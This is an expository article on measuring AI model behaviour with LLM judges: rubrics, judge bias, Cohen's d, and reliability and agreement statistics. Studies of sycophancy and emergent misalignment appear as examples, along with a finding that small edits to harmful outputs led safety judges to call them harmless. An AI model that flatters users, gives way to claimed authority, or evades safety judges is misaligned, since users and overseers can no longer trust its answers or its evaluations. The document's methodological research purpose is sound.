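# Validating LLM-judge scores and interpreting large group differences in model behaviour

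## What does it mean for one language model to score another's behaviour?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, differ in behaviour as well as ability. Some flatter their users more than others, for example, or give in more easily under pressure. There is no answer key for such behaviour. Human raters can score the transcripts, but they are slow and expensive, so since about 2023 researchers have increasingly used another language model instead, a practice they call "LLM-as-a-judge". The *judge* is the model that does the scoring, the *evaluated models* are the ones whose behaviour it scores, and the *rubric* is the written criteria and scale that researchers give the judge to apply.

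Researchers now use judge scores to support claims about whole groups of models, such as that one kind of developer releases safer models than another. They usually report the difference between two group averages, often as Cohen's d, which divides the difference by the spread of the scores. A large value may mean that the models behave differently, but it may also come from the rubric, the judge, or how researchers sorted the models into groups.

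### From one response to a group average

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) ran the whole procedure on 24 models. One of their scenarios tests sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A simulated user has a business whose unit economics (what it earns and spends on each customer) do not add up, and claims experience with a startup accelerator. The scenario tests whether the evaluated model maintains its criticism after the user makes this claim.

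The judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, reads the conversation together with the rubric. Under the part of the rubric specific to this scenario, a model passes if it maintains the critique and fails if it reverses its position because of claimed authority rather than evidence. The rest is a general scale from 1, for a response that shows exactly the problem being tested, to 5, for an exemplary one. A reply that the numbers were probably fine after all, given the user's background, should score 1. A reply that maintained the criticism a little clumsily might score 4.

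The remaining steps are arithmetic. Petrova and Burden averaged each model's scores across 904 scenarios, which gave overall scores from 2.92 to 4.66. They then averaged these by group, getting 4.05 for closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, and 3.41 for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Petrova and Burden give the gap as 0.65 points. The reply about unit economics supplies one of the roughly 900 scores in its model's average, which is one of the 24 averages used to calculate the gap.

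Rubrics vary in form. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which measures how much AI assistants support their users' agency, the judge lists the deductions that apply to each response. The evaluated model's scores are still averaged, here over 500 tests for each behaviour.

Both studies use *pointwise* scoring, in which the judge scores one response at a time. In *pairwise* scoring, as *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) describes it, the judge compares two candidate responses and returns a preference or a tie. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons that it wins. A pointwise judge may give consistently low or high scores, a tendency known as severity, which affects every score. Severity doesn't affect a pairwise verdict, because the same judge assesses both responses together, but the order of the responses can. Pointwise scores are easier to use for comparing groups,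 because each response has its own score that can be included in any average.

### Consistent and wrong

*Reliability* is how consistent scores are when the measurement is repeated with another run, another set of items or another judge. *Validity* is how far the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the behaviour it names. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly reliable but always wrong. Following work in political science, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two by type of error in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*. Random error reduces reliability by scattering repeated scores, while systematic error reduces validity by shifting them all in the same direction.

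Some LLM judges are consistent but biased. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on pairwise comparisons, repeating the judgments and showing each pair in both orders. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a test–retest reliability of at least 0.95, where 1 means a judge always agrees with itself. Because every pair was shown in both orders, a judge unaffected by order would pick the response in a given position half the time. Qwen 3 8B's rate differed from 50% by 19 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 12.5. Running either judge again would have reproduced the same bias. Norman and colleagues note that a judge that picked position A every time would have perfect reliability and the largest possible bias.

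### What an observed difference contains

Write T_A for the average that group A would get if every score matched the behaviour exactly, and b_A for the average error in the scores it did get. Group A's observed average is then T_A + b_A, and group B's is T_B + b_B. Subtracting one from the other gives

observed difference = (T_A − T_B) + (b_A − b_B)

This equation is true by definition, because b is the difference between the observed average and the true one. As the number of responses grows, chance errors in single scores mostly average out of b, but systematic errors remain. T is an idealisation that nobody observes directly, and it has no precise value where competent people disagree about whether a reply is sycophantic.

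The identity depends on the difference between the two errors, not on their size. The invented figures below, on a five-point scale, show how much this matters.

| Case | T_A | T_B | b_A | b_B | Observed A | Observed B | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge equally strict to both | 4.0 | 3.5 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| Judge strict to B only | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0 | −0.4 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
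| No real difference, judge strict to B | 3.7 | 3.7 | 0 | −0.5 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Judge strict to A only | 4.0 | 3.5 | −0.7 | 0 | 3.3 | 3.5 | −0.2 |

If a judge is too strict by the same amount with both groups, both averages are wrong but the difference between them is right. Differential error, meaning error that differs in size or direction between the groups, can enlarge a real difference, reverse it, or produce one where the groups behave identically. In the table, an observed difference of 0.5 is entirely real in one case and entirely error in another, and a reader cannot tell which from the scores alone.

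Equal treatment is also a stricter condition than it sounds. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, works with judges that return only "correct" or "incorrect". If θ is the true share of correct responses, q₁ the judge's rate of accepting correct ones and q₀ its rate of rejecting incorrect ones, the judge will accept a share

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

If a judge has the same q₁ and q₀ for two groups, the observed difference between them is (θ_A − θ_B)(q₁ + q₀ − 1). For example, if the judge accepts 90% of correct responses and rejects 80% of incorrect ones, a true gap of 30 points would appear as 21. Identical error rates therefore shrink a difference but cannot create one, and they cannot reverse it unless the judge is worse than chance.

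Unequal rates can do both, and they occur in practice. Fiedler had one judge, Mistral Large, mark the answers of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with known answers. In mathematics the true difference in accuracy was only +0.003, but the judge's raw verdicts gave a difference of −0.046. The judge did worse in biology. Youden's J, defined as q₁ + q₀ − 1, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. It was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge was scarcely better than guessing on Gemma's.

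One cause of such gaps is that the judge and the model it scores make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same wrong answer itself. The judges in that study overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider, and scored stronger ones less generously. When a judge compares a weak group with a strong group, its scores therefore contain a different amount of error for each.

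Petrova and Burden found a gap of 0.65 points between the groups. To check the judge, they had five people rate each of 50 scenarios, and the judge's scores differed from the average human score by 0.54 points on average. That is nearly as large as the gap, but it need not matter, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a group, and a bias that affects both groups equally cancels when the groups are compared. The 0.54 figure pools both groups, so it cannot show whether the bias was equal. Petrova and Burden also found negligible favouritism when Claude judged Claude models, which rules out one way the judge's errors could differ between groups, but only for three of the 24 models.

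### Four explanations for a large difference

A large difference in scores between groups has four possible explanations. The models may behave differently. The rubric may raise or lower scores for something other than the behaviour it names. The judge may make more errors on one group. Or the way the groups were selected may have made them differ in some other respect that accounts for the gap.

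A rubric can produce misleading scores even when the judge applies it perfectly. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, describe a user who insists that the earth is flat and has just been humiliated for saying so. A good reply keeps to the facts and is kind about the humiliation. They argue that some sycophancy benchmarks count acknowledging the user's feelings as sycophancy, so they can penalise warranted warmth. Under such a rubric, a group of warm models would look more sycophantic than a group of cold ones that concede just as much. This is differential error in the identity, but replacing the judge would not remove it. Pulipaka and colleagues instead score keeping to the facts and acknowledging feelings on separate axes.

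The selection of groups affects the other term. Even if b_A and b_B are equal, so that the whole observed difference is real, it may come from something other than the property used to label the groups. Petrova and Burden sorted their models by developer. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B is open-weight, but the published group averages match the model scores if it is counted as closed. Moving it to the open group gives averages of 4.07 for closed models and 3.44 for open ones, a gap of 0.64, so this choice hardly matters. Capability could matter much more. Across the 19 models for which they had data, overall alignment correlated at 0.72 with an index of general capability. If the closed models are also more capable, much of the gap might appear between any strong set and any weak set, however their developers release them.

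### How rarely researchers check

Telling these explanations apart takes evidence beyond the judge's scores, most obviously human ratings of the same responses. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) measured how often researchers collect and use such ratings. The version that circulated as *Order in the Evaluation Court* (2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 14,171 papers at four language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept 3,334 papers on the 30 most common text-generation tasks. Of these, 433 used both a judge and human raters, and 254 explicitly compared the two.

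The often-repeated figure of "fewer than 8%" comes from dividing those 254 papers by all 3,334, including the many that used no judge. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites it as a share of the studies that used a judge, but that share is about 37% (254 of 679). More than six in ten papers that used a judge therefore had no explicit comparison against people.

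*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) looked at EMNLP papers on long-form text generation. The share that used both LLM judges and people to rate the same qualities rose from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025.

In a 2025 position paper at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Chehbouni and colleagues argued that researchers had adopted LLM judges faster than they had scrutinised them. They examined four assumptions behind this use: that judges can stand in for people, that they are capable evaluators, that they scale, and that they are cheap.

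The case for LLM judges depends mostly on the assumption that they can stand in for people. Early studies justified judges by showing that their scores correlated with human scores. That works only if the human scores are sound, and Chehbouni and colleagues point to two decades of vague instructions and shifting definitions in human evaluation. Their example is SummEval, a set of human-rated summaries that many researchers use to validate judges. The original annotators had a definition of fluency and rated five summaries side by side on a scale of 1 to 5. Of three later papers that tested judges on the same data, one used its own definition, one gave none, and the scales included 1–3, 1–10 and 1–100. If a judge's scores correlate with the annotators' under these conditions, it is unclear what the two agree about.

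On capability, the paper cites evidence that judges substitute their own reading of a criterion for the one in the prompt and blur separate criteria together. In one experiment, small changes to harmful outputs led safety judges to misclassify up to 100% of them as harmless. Scale creates another problem because developers also use judges to produce training data and feedback. A model may therefore have learned from a model closely related to the judge that later scores it, which inflates its scores. On cost, the paper points to Amazon's crowd-work platform Mechanical Turk, which researchers once welcomed as cheap and scalable, but where data quality later declined.

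The paper argues from a selective reading of the literature, as its authors acknowledge, and parts of it are now dated. Judges' preference for longer answers, one of the biases it lists, was close to zero in all 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that judges' ratings of sentiment and toxicity were within 0.11 points of human ratings on average, on a seven-point scale, although equally accurate judges differed widely in leniency. These results weaken the claim that judges are poor instruments in general, but they don't determine b_A − b_B for any particular pair of groups, because a judge can be accurate on average and still err more for one group than for the other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends measuring error against known answers separately for each pairing of judge and evaluated model. Fiedler reaches a similar conclusion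 but notes that this requires new human labels for every model in the comparison, which cancels part of the saving that made judges attractive.

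## What does Cohen's d say about a difference, and when does it mislead?

Petrova and Burden's gap of 0.65 points between closed and open-weight models is hard to interpret without knowing how much scores vary within each group. The gap separates the groups completely if the models in each score within a tenth of a point of one another, but if scores within each group range over two points, many open models will score higher than many closed ones.

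Cohen's d expresses the gap between two group means as a multiple of the spread within the groups. This lets researchers compare results from scales of different lengths. But anything that changes the spread also changes d, even if the gap stays the same.

### Calculating d and its uncertainty

For two groups with averages M_A and M_B,

d = (M_A − M_B) / s

where s is the pooled standard deviation:

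s = √{[(n_A − 1)s_A² + (n_B − 1)s_B²] / (n_A + n_B − 2)}

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of observations in the two groups, and s_A and s_B are the groups' standard deviations, roughly how far a typical observation is from its group's average. If one group of models averages 4.0 and another 3.4, and the pooled standard deviation is 0.3, then d is 2.

In small samples d tends to come out too large. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, recommends reporting a corrected version, Hedges' g:

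g = d × [1 − 3 / (4(n_A + n_B) − 9)]

The correction shrinks quickly as groups grow. It reduces a d of 2 to 1.81 with five models per group, but only to 1.96 with 22.

Imprecision is a bigger problem. Meta-analysts, who combine results from many studies, use an approximate formula for the variance of d, which appears for example in an ecological review, *The impacts of hydropower on freshwater macroinvertebrate richness*:

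V = (n_A + n_B) / (n_A × n_B) + d² / [2(n_A + n_B)]

An approximate 95% confidence interval is d ± 1.96√V. For d = 2 with five models per group, V is 10/25 + 4/20 = 0.6, and the interval runs from 0.48 to 3.52. With 22 models per group, V is 44/484 + 4/88 = 0.136, and the interval runs from 1.28 to 2.72. The smaller study's interval is wide enough to include both moderate and very large differences. The formula is rough for groups as small as five, and it assumes the models are independent, which may not be true of models from the same developer.

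The interval also covers only the luck of the sample. Section 1 split the observed gap into a true difference, T_A − T_B, and a difference in error, b_A − b_B. Dividing by s gives

d = (T_A − T_B)/s + (b_A − b_B)/s

Adding more models narrows the interval around this sum but does not remove the second term. If the judge is stricter with one group, the estimated difference will still be biased, however narrow the interval.

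### What the values look like

If scores in both groups follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the same spread, d determines how much the two distributions overlap and how likely a randomly chosen member of the higher group is to outscore a randomly chosen member of the lower one. The overlap is 2Φ(−d/2) and the chance of outscoring is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x (Perugini, Calignano and Pastore, 2026, *Not normal*). The last column below gives the equivalent correlation for two groups of equal size, r = d/√(d² + 4).

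| d | Overlap | Chance of outscoring | Equivalent r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92% | 56% | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 64% | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 69% | 71% | 0.37 |
| 2 | 32% | 92% | 0.71 |
| 4 | 4.6% | 99.8% | 0.89 |

If you pick one member at random from each group and guess that the one from the group with the higher mean scores higher, you will be right slightly more than half the time at d = 0.2 and almost always at d = 4.

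These translations are less robust than d itself. Perugini and colleagues simulated pairs of samples, varying the gap, spread, skew and sample size. Cohen's d recovered the true standardised gap with little bias in all conditions. The overlap calculated from d was inaccurate when one group was five times as spread out as the other, and the estimated chance that a member of one group outscores a member of the other was biased when the averages differed. They recommend plotting the data and, where the shapes differ, measuring the overlap directly from the distributions. When a study has only a dozen models, it is simpler to print all twelve averages.

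### Small, medium and large

Cohen suggested calling a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. He meant these labels for planning studies, when researchers must guess the size of an effect to decide how many participants they need. He recommended them "only when no better basis" was available, and later told friends he regretted suggesting them at all, according to *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (Funder and Ozer, 2019).

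Funder and Ozer call the labels meaningless without a frame of reference, because a reader has to ask "large compared to what?" or "large for what purpose?". They prefer to compare an effect with familiar ones, or to work out its consequences. One of their comparisons is the average difference in height between men and women, which has an r of 0.67, equivalent to a d of about 1.8 for groups of equal size. A d of 2 between two groups of models is therefore a slightly larger separation than the one between men's and women's heights.

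They also offer "somewhat tongue-in-cheek" revised guidelines, in which a correlation of 0.10 is small, 0.20 medium and 0.30 large (d of about 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6). They say that in psychology a correlation of 0.40 or more (d of about 0.87 or more) is "likely to be a gross overestimate" that will rarely appear in a large sample or a replication. One review they cite covered 708 correlations from social and personality psychology, each pooled from many studies. The average was 0.19, and only a quarter exceeded 0.29.

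Some researchers don't accept even revised labels. Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022) argue in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?* that no effect is small or large in isolation. They want researchers to compare an effect with its costs, other effects in the same setting, or a benchmark the researchers have justified.

### Do expectations from psychology carry over to models?

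By Funder and Ozer's standard, almost any d of 2 between groups of models would be a gross overestimate. Whether that standard applies to models depends on why they distrust large effects in people.

One reason is that small samples produce erratic estimates, and journals tend to publish the ones that reach significance. Funder and Ozer give the example of two experiments, each with 30 people, in which participants walked more slowly after unscrambling words associated with old age. The correlations were 0.48 and 0.38, close to the correlation between height and weight among American adults, but later attempts to reproduce the finding have mostly failed. This reason applies fully to models too. Petrova and Burden compared 24 models in total, fewer than the number of people in either experiment.

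The other reason is that human behaviour has many causes, so any one of them can account for only a small part of the variation. This is less true of models. A developer can train a model to refuse one kind of request almost every time, and a single instruction in a prompt can change every response that follows. Large differences are therefore easier to produce in models than in people.

Averaging also matters, because single human acts are harder to predict than averages over many acts. Funder and Ozer cite a 1979 study by Epstein in which people's average behaviour over 14 days correlated at 0.80 to 0.90 with their average over the preceding 14 days. A model's score is usually an average over hundreds of responses, so it is more like Epstein's two-week averages than the single measurements behind most correlations in psychology.

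Some studies repeat human experiments with language models as the participants, which allows a direct comparison of effects. According to *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), models in these replications often show larger effects than people do, and sometimes show significant effects where the original study found none. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes the same tendency. Because of it, some researchers propose using simulated participants mainly to rank interventions, not to estimate how well each one works.

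Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed figures in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*. They took 14 studies that Many Labs 2, a large replication project, had repeated with human participants. They put the same questions to four models and collected 1,000 responses for each set-up. They also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. At the two lowest temperatures, 12 effects exceeded 4.0 in size, and the largest was 21.6. No human effect exceeded 2.0 in either Many Labs 2 or the original studies.

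One question is whether a company vice-president intentionally caused a side effect of a business decision. People are more likely to say yes when the side effect is harmful than when it is helpful. At a temperature of 1.0, d was 0.70 for Llama 3 8B, 1.70 for Qwen 2 7B, 3.04 for Mistral 7B and 10.39 for GPT-4o. At a temperature of 0.1, Mistral's d was 6.36. Lowering the temperature makes Mistral's responses more alike without changing its training or the question.

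The human and model figures have different denominators. The human d divides by the variation among thousands of different people, whereas the model's d divides by the variation among repeated answers from one model to one question, which can be close to zero. A ceiling based on human figures therefore can't be applied to model figures. A d of 2 would be extraordinary in psychology, but that alone doesn't make it suspect or impressive as a difference between groups of models.

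### Why the denominator decides the result

The same choice arises when researchers compare groups of models, because they can calculate the spread over single responses or over model averages. Suppose two groups' average scores differ by 0.3 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Each model gives 300 responses, and the scores of one model's responses have a standard deviation of 1.5. Within each group, the models' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.15.

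If each response counts as one observation, the spread is about 1.5 and d is 0.3/1.5 = 0.2. If each model counts as one observation, d uses the spread of the model averages. That spread combines the real differences between models (0.15) with the chance error in an average of 300 responses (1.5/√300 = 0.087). The result is √(0.15² + 0.087²) = 0.173, so d is 0.3/0.173 = 1.7.

By Cohen's labels, the first result is small and the second is more than twice the threshold for large, although the gap is 0.3 points in both. Both calculations are correct. Someone who wants to know how different a single reply is likely to be should use the 0.2, which means that a random reply from the higher group outscores one from the lower group only about 56% of the time. For choosing between models, the right figure is the 1.7, which means that a random model from the higher group has a higher average over 300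 responses than one from the lower group about 89% of the time.

The value over model averages also depends on how many responses the researchers collect:

| Responses per model | Chance error in each average | Spread of model averages | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.96 |
| 300 | 0.087 | 0.17 | 1.73 |
| 3,000 | 0.027 | 0.15 | 1.97 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.15 | 2.00 |

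A research team that runs a longer test will therefore report a larger d for the same models and behaviour. The shrinkage in the upper rows is called attenuation, the weakening of an effect by unreliable scores. The table assumes that chance errors in different models' averages are unrelated. If all the models answer the same prompts, a difficult prompt lowers every average, so the averages scatter less than the table implies and d is closer to 2.

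The choice between responses and model averages also affects the confidence interval. With ten models per group, an analyst who counts responses has 3,000 observations on each side, and the formula gives an interval of about 0.15 to 0.25 around d = 0.2. That interval is too narrow because it treats 300 responses from one model as if they came from 300 different models. If the analyst uses the ten averages per group instead, the uncertainty in the 0.3-point gap is about ±0.15, which doubles the width of the interval for the response-level d, to roughly 0.1 to 0.3. The d of 1.7 over model averages has an interval of about 0.7 to 2.8.

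When researchers test the same models under two conditions, for example with and without pressure from the user, they can use a third denominator, the standard deviation of the models' changes. Dividing the average change by it gives a version of d that Lakens writes as d_z. If the model averages have the same standard deviation in both conditions and correlate at r across them, the standard deviation of the changes is √(2(1 − r)) times that value. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.3 in each condition and pressure moves the average by 0.15 points, dividing by 0.3 gives d = 0.5. The same change gives d_z = 1.1 if r is 0.9, and d_z = 2.5 if r is 0.98.

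Lakens describes a disagreement about which effect size to report. Some researchers want one that they can compare across designs, and they regard d_z as an overestimate. Others argue that differences between individuals are irrelevant when the question is whether a treatment changes them. For models, d_z is a good measure of how uniformly they respond to pressure, but a poor measure of how much pressure changes their behaviour relative to the existing differences between models. Readers will usually assume that a figure labelled "Cohen's d" measures this relative change.

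The choice of models also affects the denominator of Cohen's d. Several versions of one model family tend to score alike, which lowers the spread. Splitting the models into two groups at the median of a related score can also lower it.

Cohen's d divides a difference by the spread of scores, so a small spread magnifies a judge's errors as much as real differences. In the example above, the spread of model averages was 0.173. If the two groups behaved identically but the judge scored one of them 0.3 points too low, d would still be 1.7, which is very large. On a ten-point scale, a bias of 0.3 points is easy to miss when reading individual transcripts.

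### Floors and near-constant outputs

The denominator can also shrink because of a floor effect, in which scores cluster at the bottom of the scale. Many rubrics for harmful behaviour give the lowest score when the behaviour is absent, so well-behaved models mostly receive that score.

Suppose that on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 means no sycophancy, one group of models averages 1.05 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A second group of the same size averages 1.55 with a standard deviation of 0.40. Both averages are near the bottom of the scale, half a point apart. The pooled standard deviation is 0.285, so d is 1.75. Some researchers instead use Glass's delta, which divides by the standard deviation of the comparison group alone, as *Standardized mean differences in meta‐analysis* explains. Delta is 10 if the first group is the comparison group and 1.25 if the second is.

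Scores for single responses can inflate d in the same way, without any averaging. If 99% of one group's responses score 1 and the rest score 2, while 99% of the other group's score 2 and the rest score 1, the gap is 0.98 points and d is 9.8. The groups are almost perfectly distinguishable, but only about one point apart on a ten-point scale. If every response in each group were identical, s would be zero and d would be undefined. Saynova and colleagues repeatedly found this at low temperatures, where some models gave the same answer every time.

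Cohen's d can also understate an important difference when most scores are at the floor of the scale. Suppose every response in one group scores 1, while in the other group 90% score 1 and 10% score 9. The averages differ by 0.8 points, but the occasional extreme scores raise the pooled standard deviation to 1.7, so d is only 0.47. That is just below medium by Cohen's labels, although one group misbehaves severely in a tenth of its responses and the other never does. Perugini and colleagues note more generally that skewed scores can inflate the pooled standard deviation and so reduce d.

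One striking published value is d = 10.98, from *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026). Few-shot prompting means giving a model a few worked examples before the question. The study had five models sort 200 news articles into four topics and compared their answers with known labels, so it used no judge. The reported d describes the improvement in Llama 3.1 8B, whose F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1) rose from 0.525 with no examples to 0.866 with two.

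The paper warns readers not to take the value of d literally. It attributes the value to both the large gap and the near-zero variance when the model had no examples. The model failed so consistently in that condition that the denominator of d was tiny. The paper also notes that d assumes normally distributed outcomes, which these were not. It interprets the value as showing only that the effect is too large for the normal model to describe.

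The warning is sound, but their other results suggest a different cause. For Gemini Flash Lite they report d = 1.70 with a p-value of 0.23, meaning that a gain at least this large would arise by chance 23% of the time. With 200 articles in each condition, a true d of 1.70 would put the gain about 17 standard errors from zero, and the p-value would be close to zero. Dividing the reported gains by the reported d values gives denominators of 0.031 for Llama, 0.024 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.021 for Gemini. These are close to the standard errors implied by the study's confidence intervals for the same results, which range from about 0.020 to 0.033.

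Dwivedi and Soni therefore seem to have divided by a standard error, which measures how precisely 200 articles determine an average, instead of the standard deviation of single answers. The variance was also not near zero. Llama's interval without examples runs from 0.46 to 0.59, which is wider than its interval with two examples. If we treat F1 as roughly the share of correct answers, single answers have a standard deviation of about 0.43 and d is about 0.8, which is still large by Cohen's labels but not unusual. A standard error also shrinks as the test grows, so with 20,000 articles the same improvement would have produced a "d" of about 110.

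Researchers can screen for near-constant outputs before they compare anything. Sharma, Mampally and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Coherence*, had models fill in a questionnaire about abortion stigma on behalf of 627 invented people. They excluded one model, Gemma 3 4B, because its scores on one part of the questionnaire hardly varied and its answers on another were inconsistent. For the other models, they calculated d against a human sample and got values from −1.74 to 1.09. They treated these results as descriptive only, because repeated answers to fixed prompts are not a random sample from any population.

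### Reporting the raw difference beside d

Standardised measures mix up an effect's size with its consistency. Funder and Ozer give an imaginary example in which the correlation between education and salary is close to 1, but each extra year of education adds only one dollar, a trivial effect. They recommend reporting the raw difference alongside the standardised one wherever possible. *Benchmarks*, a chapter of an online guide to effect sizes, gives similar advice and quotes the statistician Gene Glass and his co-authors, for whom an effect size of 2.0 might be "poor" and one of 0.1 "good", depending on costs and benefits.

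Raw differences also have a weakness, since a point on a rubric has no natural meaning. For the same responses, one judge's scores may run from 2 to 9 and another's from 5 to 8.5. If the second judge has only compressed the scale, its raw gap between groups is half as large but d is the same, which is a good reason to keep d. But d alone doesn't show whether the gap is three points or three hundredths of a point.

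If a rubric defines a failing score, researchers can convert a gap in average scores into a difference in failure rates. Suppose the scores in the example with the 0.3-point gap are normally distributed with averages of 7.0 and 6.7, and a score below 4 means that a reply could do harm. About 2.3% of replies from the higher-scoring group would then fail, compared with 3.6% from the lower-scoring group. Although the response-level d is only 0.2, the lower-scoring group produces over 50% more failures, or about 13,000 more per million replies.

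Such a calculation meets Primbs and colleagues' demand that researchers justify calling a small effect important. They also suggest comparing an effect with a maximal positive control, the largest effect that a deliberate manipulation can produce. Researchers can easily do this for models by instructing one set to flatter the user and another to be blunt, then having the same judge score both with the same rubric. If the instructed models differ by two points, a gap of 0.3 points between ordinary groups is 15% of the difference that the instructions produced, whatever the value of d.

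## How reliable are a judge's scores, and what do agreement figures leave out?

Studies that use a judge usually report how well its scores match those of people, other judges, or the same judge on a second run. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) lists accuracy, correlation, Cohen's kappa and the intraclass correlation among the common measures. These measure different things, and a judge can do well on all of them and still score one group of models more strictly than another.

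### Measures of agreement

Percentage agreement, the share of responses on which two judges give the same verdict, is misleading when the behaviour is rare. Suppose two judges each flag 5 of 100 responses as deceptive, but only 2 responses are on both lists. The judges agree on those 2 and on the 92 that neither flagged, so agreement is 94%, even though they agree on only 2 of the 8 responses that at least one of them flagged.

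Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each judge kept its number of flags but assigned them at random. In the example, both judges would by chance flag a response 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time and both would pass it 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time. That makes p_e 0.905 and kappa 0.035/0.095 = 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A judge that never flagged anything would agree with either of these two 95% of the time, more often than they agree with each other, but its kappa would be 0.

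Kappa also depends on how common the behaviour is. If each judge flagged 50 responses and they still disagreed on only 6, agreement would again be 94% but kappa would be 0.88. Kappa is uninformative when the correct label never varies. RewardBench, a benchmark for judges, consists of pairs in which one response is known to be better, and its standard loading script always puts the better one in position A. Norman and colleagues point out that every judge therefore gets a kappa of 0, however accurate it is. When they shuffled the positions, kappas on the same benchmark ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

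Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for more than two judges and for ordered scales, where a one-point disagreement can count for less than a four-point disagreement. For two judges and simple labels, it is almost the same as kappa (0.37 in the example above).

For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the responses. If V_r is that variance, V_j the variance between judges' average scores, and V_e everything else, then

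ICC for one judge = V_r / (V_r + V_j + V_e)

ICC for the average of k judges = V_r / [V_r + (V_j + V_e)/k]

An ICC of 0.60 for one judge becomes 0.82 for the average of three, so a reported ICC means little unless the study states whether it applies to one judge or to an average. Some studies also drop V_j, which removes differences in severity between judges from the calculation. To measure test–retest consistency, researchers apply any of these measures to two or more runs of the same judge on the same responses.

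| Measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | How much agreement would arise by chance |
| Cohen's kappa (basic form) | How far apart two scores are |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Whether judges disagree about the ranking or only differ in severity |
| ICC for an average | How unreliable each single judge is |
| Correlation | Severity, and how much of the scale each judge uses |
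| Test–retest consistency | Every error that the judge repeats |

Comparing alpha with rank correlation can show whether judges differ only in severity or disagree about which responses are better. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had three judges score the same 200 responses on each of its metrics. On one metric, alpha was only 0.42 and the rank correlation was nearly identical. This means the judges disagreed about which responses were better. If they had differed only in severity, they would have ranked the responses alike, and the rank correlation would have been much higher than alpha.

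### Random error makes d smaller

Classical test theory, which Stanford AIMS Lab sets out in its chapter, splits an observed score into a stable part and random error. Write X = S + E, where S is the average score that the judge would give over many repetitions. Reliability is the share of the variance of X that comes from S. Random errors mostly cancel in a group's average, so on average they leave the gap between groups unchanged, but they do increase the spread of scores within each group. Since d divides the gap by the spread,

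d observed = d true × √reliability

Section 2's table shows this attenuation. With 300 responses per model, its standard deviations give a reliability of 0.15²/0.173² = 0.75, which reduces d from 2.00 to 2.00 × √0.75 = 1.73.

Noise alone is therefore a poor explanation for a large difference, although it can produce one by luck in a small study. With five models per group and no real difference, 95% of d values would fall between about −1.2 and 1.2, according to the variance formula in section 2. A d of 2 would be rare unless the researchers had made many comparisons and reported the largest.

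Systematic error, by contrast, is part of S. Textbooks call S the "true score", but it includes any mistake the judge makes every time. In the notation of section 1, a group's average stable score is T + b, not T. If a judge always scores one group 0.3 points too low, a reliability coefficient counts the resulting differences between models as real. Some researchers correct d for attenuation by dividing it by √reliability, which enlarges the bias along with the real difference.

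### A judge that repeats itself

Rerunning a judge usually changes the average score over many responses very little. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions with lists as answers, had GPT-OSS 120B score three models' answers five times. Between 10% and 14% of the 9,045 answers received a different score in at least one run, but no model's average moved by more than 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1.

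Single scores are less stable, especially at high temperatures. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at a temperature of 0 but as little as 70% of the time at a temperature of 1. Part of that evidence comes from *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), which describes judges' ratings as "almost arbitrary in the worst case".

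Switching to a different judge usually changes the scores more than rerunning the same one. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the models' responses from 0 to 10. On a second run, it gave 94% of responses the same score, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.98. But when GPT-4.1-mini scored 100 of the same responses, alpha between the two judges was only 0.63.

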